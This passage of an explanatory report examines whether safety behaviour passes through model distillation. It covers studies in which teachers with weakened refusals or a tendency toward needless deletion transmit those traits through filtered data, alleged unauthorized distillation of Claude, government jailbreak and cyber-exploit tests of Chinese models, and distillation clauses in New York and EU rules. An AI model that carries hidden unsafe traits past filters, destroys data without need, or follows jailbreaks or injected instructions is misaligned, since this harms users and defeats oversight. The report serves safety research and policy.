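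On-policy distillation narrows the difference. It passed a preference for bears to the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The teacher's probabilities explain some of this, since they include how likely the teacher is to say "bear" at every position. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the loss, almost nothing passed from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million. DeepSeek's students trained only on text, so they had no access to their teacher's probabilities.

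Distillation within one model family might pass on more of the teacher's traits, but models in the same family don't necessarily share weights. The weights of Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B have different shapes, so the theorem doesn't cover that pair. The theorem applies most closely when both models are further-trained copies of the same model, for example when a developer uses a specialized version of a chat model to write training data for the general version.

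### Traits closer to safety

Liking owls is harmless, and a safety trait might transfer differently. Three studies tested safety traits. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened their teachers' refusals. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained teachers to delete things too readily. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, made some teachers more willing to risk harming people and others less willing.

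| Study | Bad traits | Good traits | Teacher → student |
|---|---|---|---|
| König and colleagues | weak refusal | none | Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, each to itself |
| Dang and colleagues | needless deletion, careless file permissions | choosing reversible actions | several Llama and Qwen models to themselves; Llama 8B to 3B and back; Llama 8B to Qwen2.5 7B |
| Tang and Yen | accepting harm | avoiding harm | Qwen3 32B and Mistral 24B, each to Qwen2.5 7B, Ministral 8B and Granite 8B |

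König and colleagues subtracted the refusal direction from each teacher's activations at several strengths. The weakened teachers answered 1,000 harmless prompts, and fresh copies of the original models trained on the answers. They measured the result with a transfer ratio:

transfer ratio = (student of weakened teacher − student of normal teacher) ÷ (weakened teacher − normal teacher)

This resembles the share of the gap recovered, except that the baseline is a second student, trained on a normal teacher's answers. The comparison therefore excludes the loss of refusals that further training of any kind might cause. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, on 100 harmful requests.

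| Strength | Llama teacher | Qwen teacher | Llama student | Qwen student | Llama ratio | Qwen ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | – | – |
| 0.10 | 14 | 23 | 1 | 12 | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 59 | 5 | 25 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 83 | 25 | 41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 92 | 33 | 60 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

Qwen became steadily less safe, while Llama stayed safe until its teacher was almost fully compromised. The training data may still have shown the trait, though. The filter removed garbled answers but not ones that sounded unusually eager or left out a warning, and a student could learn those habits by imitating the answers. No one tested a teacher steered to refuse more, which would show whether safe behavior passes to a student as easily as unsafe behavior.

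### Deletion that survived the filter

Dang and colleagues filtered much more strictly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right answer, then had it write 400 plans for safe tasks such as producing reports. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or used a word such as "remove" or "wipe", and trained the students on the rest.

On ambiguous tasks, such as what to do about a suspicious file, the biased students chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Part of this increase was unrelated to deletion, since the rate also rose to 16.4% for students of a teacher trained on unrelated harmless tasks, apparently because they had learned to act at once instead of investigating. When the models could investigate before acting, 33.9% of the biased students' attempts destroyed something,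 compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for students whose teacher had learned reversible actions in the same format.

The results varied greatly between training runs. Three runs of the same 8B experiment gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. With a Llama teacher and Qwen students, the average rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, but one of the three students ended up well below the original Qwen model. The control students were all Llama models, so the rise is weak evidence that the trait crossed between families.

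The filter may even have helped pass on the trait. It removed 39–84% of the biased 8B teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers', so which tasks survived could carry information. This can't be the whole explanation, because the trait also passed between copies of larger Qwen models, where the filter kept most of the data. A second language model checked the surviving plans and found only one more to remove, and the students trained on the result were no safer.

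The one cautious trait, a preference for reversible actions, passed strongly from teacher to students. The students chose reversible actions in 82.7% of tasks that called for deletion, compared with 1.0% for the original model. But the filter left reversible actions in the data, so the students may have simply imitated them.

### Harm avoidance in science answers

*Imprinting*, from October 2026, is the best evidence that a good trait can pass to a different model. Tang and Yen trained copies of one teacher in opposite directions on 22 short scenarios. The copies then answered ordinary science and mathematics questions, and the students trained only on correct answers to a shared set of those questions. The table shows how often each model, acting as an agent, gave up some progress toward its goal to avoid a stated risk to people.

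| Model (%) | Harm-accepting teacher | Unmodified teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, the teacher | 24.9 | 50.6 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, student | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, student | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

The two extreme teachers were 31 points apart. Their students were 28 points apart for Qwen2.5 and 23 for Granite, which comes from a different company. That is far more transfer than number lists usually produce between different models, perhaps because written explanations leave more room for a shared style of thinking. The harm-avoiding students also became more cautious when only property was at risk, so some of their gain is general caution. Mistral teachers had a weaker effect, and little effect on Granite.

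The trait was hard to remove. The two teachers would have chosen different next words at only about 2% of positions, and leaving those positions out of the training reduced the difference between students by 29% for Qwen2.5 and 59% for Granite. Having another model rewrite the answers didn't eliminate the trait either. Further training on pairs of better and worse responses made the students more careful, but students of the harm-accepting teacher remained less careful than students of the unmodified one.

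Such an effect might help explain why the 70B R1 student moved toward R1 on all six English safety tests, even though the two models started from different weights. DeepSeek's general data could also explain the shift.

None of this shows that refusal passes through unrelated data. Tang and Yen found no consistent pattern in their students' responses to harmful requests, but their teachers hardly differed on those tests, so there was little difference to pass on. In a direct test, a teacher that reliably refuses harmful requests and a copy of it with its refusals removed would solve the same mathematics problems. Two copies of a base model from another family would then each train on one teacher's solutions. Any difference in how often these two students refused would have come from the teachers.

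## Distillation by outsiders and what release rules assume

American AI companies warn that rivals who distill their models without permission copy the capability but not the safeguards. The warning is consistent with what researchers have measured in small student models, but the documents that give it rely on inference. Government tests of the accused companies' models give the warning mixed support. New York adopted a clause on distilled models in December 2025 and dropped it three months later.

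### What the accusers counted

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It argued that models built this way are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that stop people from using Claude for bioweapons or cyberattacks. SCSP, a US think tank, reported in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (October 2026) that Anthropic later also accused operators linked to Alibaba.

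| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Alleged targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

These are Anthropic's own counts, and SCSP cautions that they are not independently verified. DeepSeek's six student models trained on about 800,000 examples, so the collections attributed to the other three companies are easily large enough to affect a model, if the companies trained on them.

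Anthropic traced accounts and requests but reported no safety test of a model trained on Claude's answers, so its conclusion about safeguards is an inference. The inference is reasonable, because answers to ordinary coding requests would contain few refusals for a student model to learn.

Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from such topics. That would complicate the argument, because DeepSeek would have been deliberately distilling a kind of restraint, although a different kind from the one Anthropic has in mind.

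The Frontier Model Forum's brief, published the same day, goes further and says that distilled models remain good at coding but pick up "little, if any" of their teachers' safety training. It gives no measurements either. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, so the brief is hardly independent confirmation.

The Forum separates authorized distillation, such as a company shrinking its own flagship model, from adversarial distillation, which often breaks the owner's terms of use. A given set of answers has the same effect on the small model whether or not the distillation is authorized. A company that distilled its own model only on algebra would end up with as few refusals as an outsider who did the same, but it could add its own safety data.

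In September 2026 three US security agencies issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). It names the four companies in the table plus StepFun and Z.ai, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies are mainly concerned about the loss of technology. Their summary covers the scale of the copying, the routes the companies used and the money they saved, but includes no test of how the resulting models behave.

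In the advisory, the agencies say DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train R1 and V3. But those two teachers came out more than six months after R1, so they can only have contributed to later versions. If the broader accusation is right, R1 was itself partly distilled from American models, and the six models distilled from R1 are a second generation.

### The replies

China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory the next day. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a common and neutral technique, and accused Washington of a double standard, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. In July the ministry had said that many American companies trained on Chinese models.

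This answers the charge of theft but not the one about safeguards, since a common practice can still produce unsafe models. The point about double standards is still useful, because the same reasoning applies to American companies if they have distilled Chinese models. Their student models would be about as safe as the companies' own later training made them.

Critics also point to the accusers' interests. Liu Wei, a Beijing researcher whom Chen and Li quote, says Washington wants to preserve its lead. Anthropic does have a stake, because it sells access to the models in question and wants tighter control of chip exports. In the same post, it argues that the rapid progress of Chinese labs doesn't show that export controls have failed, because much of that progress depends on capabilities taken from American models.

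A motive is a good reason to ask for measurements, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Anthropic is unusually well placed to provide these measurements because it observed the exchanges. It could train one copy of an open base model on Claude's answers to similar requests and another on the same amount of text from elsewhere, then publish both refusal rates.

A stronger objection is that a company can distill first and add safety training later. Training on a thousand well-chosen examples made three of the R1 students safer than the ordinary instruct versions. Whether a finished model refuses harmful requests therefore depends heavily on how much effort its maker puts into safety, which the phrase "unlikely to retain" leaves out.

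### How the accused companies' models behave

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. R1-0528, an update of R1, was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, but under a common jailbreak it responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

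A newer model from another accused company did much better. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose, then repeated them using the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed.

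However, GLM-5.2's safeguards depended heavily on how a request sounded. CAISI also gave it ten tasks that involved building an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) but weren't framed as openly malicious, and it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

To compare GLM-5.2 with American models, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers and ran the American models with their external filters on. This fairly reflects what the public gets in each case, but part of the difference comes from the filters, which no student model could have inherited through distillation.

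In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The assessment gives no refusal rate for openly malicious requests, so K3 may be as selective as GLM-5.2.

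CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, for capability and political censorship but not for refusal of harmful requests. The model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. It probably didn't learn this from Claude, so Moonshot's own data or training evidently shaped some of what it will and won't say.

There is little public evidence of this kind. A former State Department official, writing in Just Security, calls US testing of Chinese models slow and sporadic. The official recalls that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months.

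### Why these tests can't isolate distillation

None of these results isolates the effect of distillation. The accused companies pretrain very large models and then give them their own reinforcement learning and safety training. If such a model rarely refuses, the cause could be distilled data, weak safety training, or reinforcement learning that rewarded finishing the task. If it often refuses, later safety training may have repaired any damage from distillation.

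A proper comparison would need a version of K3 trained without the alleged Claude data, and only Moonshot could make one. No one can calculate the share of the gap recovered either, because there are no published refusal scores for K3's starting model. SCSP similarly concedes that capability benchmarks alone can't separate a laboratory's own progress from gains due to distillation.

The Decoder's article *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the pattern of scores for Moonshot's K3 points to distillation. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws in Chrome's code, while the leading American models averaged 76%. K3 comes much closer to them on general benchmarks. The Decoder's explanation is that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Moonshot could not have collected many answers to them.

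This is plausible, but GLM-5.2, whose maker faces the same accusation, gives some reason to doubt it. The table shows CAISI's scores, in percent, for GLM-5.2 and three American models. CAISI switched off the American models' external filters for these tests.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
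| PortBench | rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench | building exploits | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 scores close to the other three models on GPQA Diamond, where all four are near the top of the scale. It scores about half as high as GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, but the gap is about the same on PortBench, which tests ordinary programming. Requests to rewrite a harmless program shouldn't trigger a hacking filter. GLM-5.2 may be weaker on hard tasks, which would explain its ExploitBench score even if it wasn't missing hacking data. CAISI and the AI Security Institute ran only cyber tests on K3, so their results don't allow the same check for that model.

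Even if filters keep hacking answers out of a student model's data, training on harmless-looking answers can still increase a hazardous capability.

### Limits that a student's maker chooses

A company can also limit a model by leaving material out of its training. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks when it trained K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks. A version of K3.1 Pro trained with that material solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81%.

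This comparison is better controlled than any of the government tests because Moonshot built the model with and without the cuts. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it kept about five-sixths of its improvement over K3. By Moonshot's count, an open model from DeepSeek already scored 85.7%, so an attacker who wanted more skill could have used that instead.

K3.1 Pro is K3 after much more training, largely reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. It came out about three months after K3, so if Anthropic's filters did limit K3's hacking ability, they didn't delay Moonshot for long.

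Such cuts in skill matter most for models with downloadable weights, because users can remove refusals more easily than they can restore a skill the model never learned. K3.1 Pro, however, kept most of its hacking skill despite the cuts. Because users can remove refusals, CAISI treats its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on misuse.

### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislators tried to cover distilled models by name. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, set two ways for a model to count as a "frontier model":

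- Its developer trained it with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a compute cost above $100 million.
- Its developer distilled it from a model of that kind, at a compute cost above $5 million.

An earlier print of the bill from the New York State Senate had no $5 million minimum.

The clause defined distillation as training a smaller model to "similar or equivalent capabilities", which assumes that capability transfers. It did not assume that safeguards transfer too, since a large developer would have needed a written safety protocol and appropriate safeguards for the student as well as the teacher.

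But it would have covered few unauthorized copies. The duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a newcomer that spent $6 million distilling Claude would have had none. The definition also covered only supervised learning, which probably leaves out using Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did. A distilled model was covered only if its teacher met the law's thresholds for training compute and cost. By DeepSeek's published costs, which the US agencies call misleading, R1 would have fallen far short, so models distilled from it would not have been covered, however capable they were.

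Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. The amendment removed the distillation clause, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The new version takes effect on January 1, 2027, and closely follows a California law already in force.

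The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now defines a frontier model by compute alone. The threshold is still 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later modifications. The definition doesn't mention the compute used to train a teacher model. The law therefore relies on a model's own training compute as a guide to how dangerous it is, but distillation is a way to get capability with much less compute.

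A student's training can fall far below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Three passes over DeepSeek's 800,000 examples would have taken roughly 5 × 10²¹ operations for the 70B student, or 0.005% of the threshold. That training closed most of the student's gap with R1 in mathematics. Its pretraining counts too, but a model of that size would need about 240 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

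The amendment also changed which incidents developers must report. The original list included unauthorized use of a frontier model if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which could have covered mass copying through fraudulent accounts. The new list covers unauthorized access to a model's weights, and only when it results in death or injury. Developers don't have to report the copying of a model's outputs unless a listed harm follows.

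### When a developer distills its own model

New York lets large developers decide when a modified model needs new disclosures. Each developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million the first time a developer fails to follow its framework.

The law requires these frameworks to cover only frontier models. When a company distills its flagship into a small model for phones, the small model has its own weights, and its training may have used far fewer operations than the 10²⁶ threshold. A framework can still require new tests for it, but the law does not. This limit assumes that a model below the threshold is too weak for it to matter whether safeguards transfer, although the smallest models in a family can be the least safe, as they were in Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

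The EU also uses a compute threshold, applying its safety duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. By the same rule of thumb, a 70B model would reach that threshold after training on about 24 trillion tokens and an 8B model after about 200 trillion, so most small student models are probably exempt.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must normally have independent evaluators assess their models above the threshold. They can skip this if they show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, according to an encyclopedia article on the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They can also be exempt from publishing safety summaries for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

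A large student distilled from an assessed model would be a natural candidate for this exemption, which depends partly on comparable benchmark performance. If the benchmarks measure only capability, granting the exemption means assuming that safety behavior transfers too, and a student that scores no higher than its teacher could qualify after losing the teacher's refusals. DeepSeek's 70B student reasoned less well than R1 but was less safe when asked to misuse a code interpreter. If the developer has to run refusal tests on the student itself, granting the exemption doesn't require any assumption about transfer.
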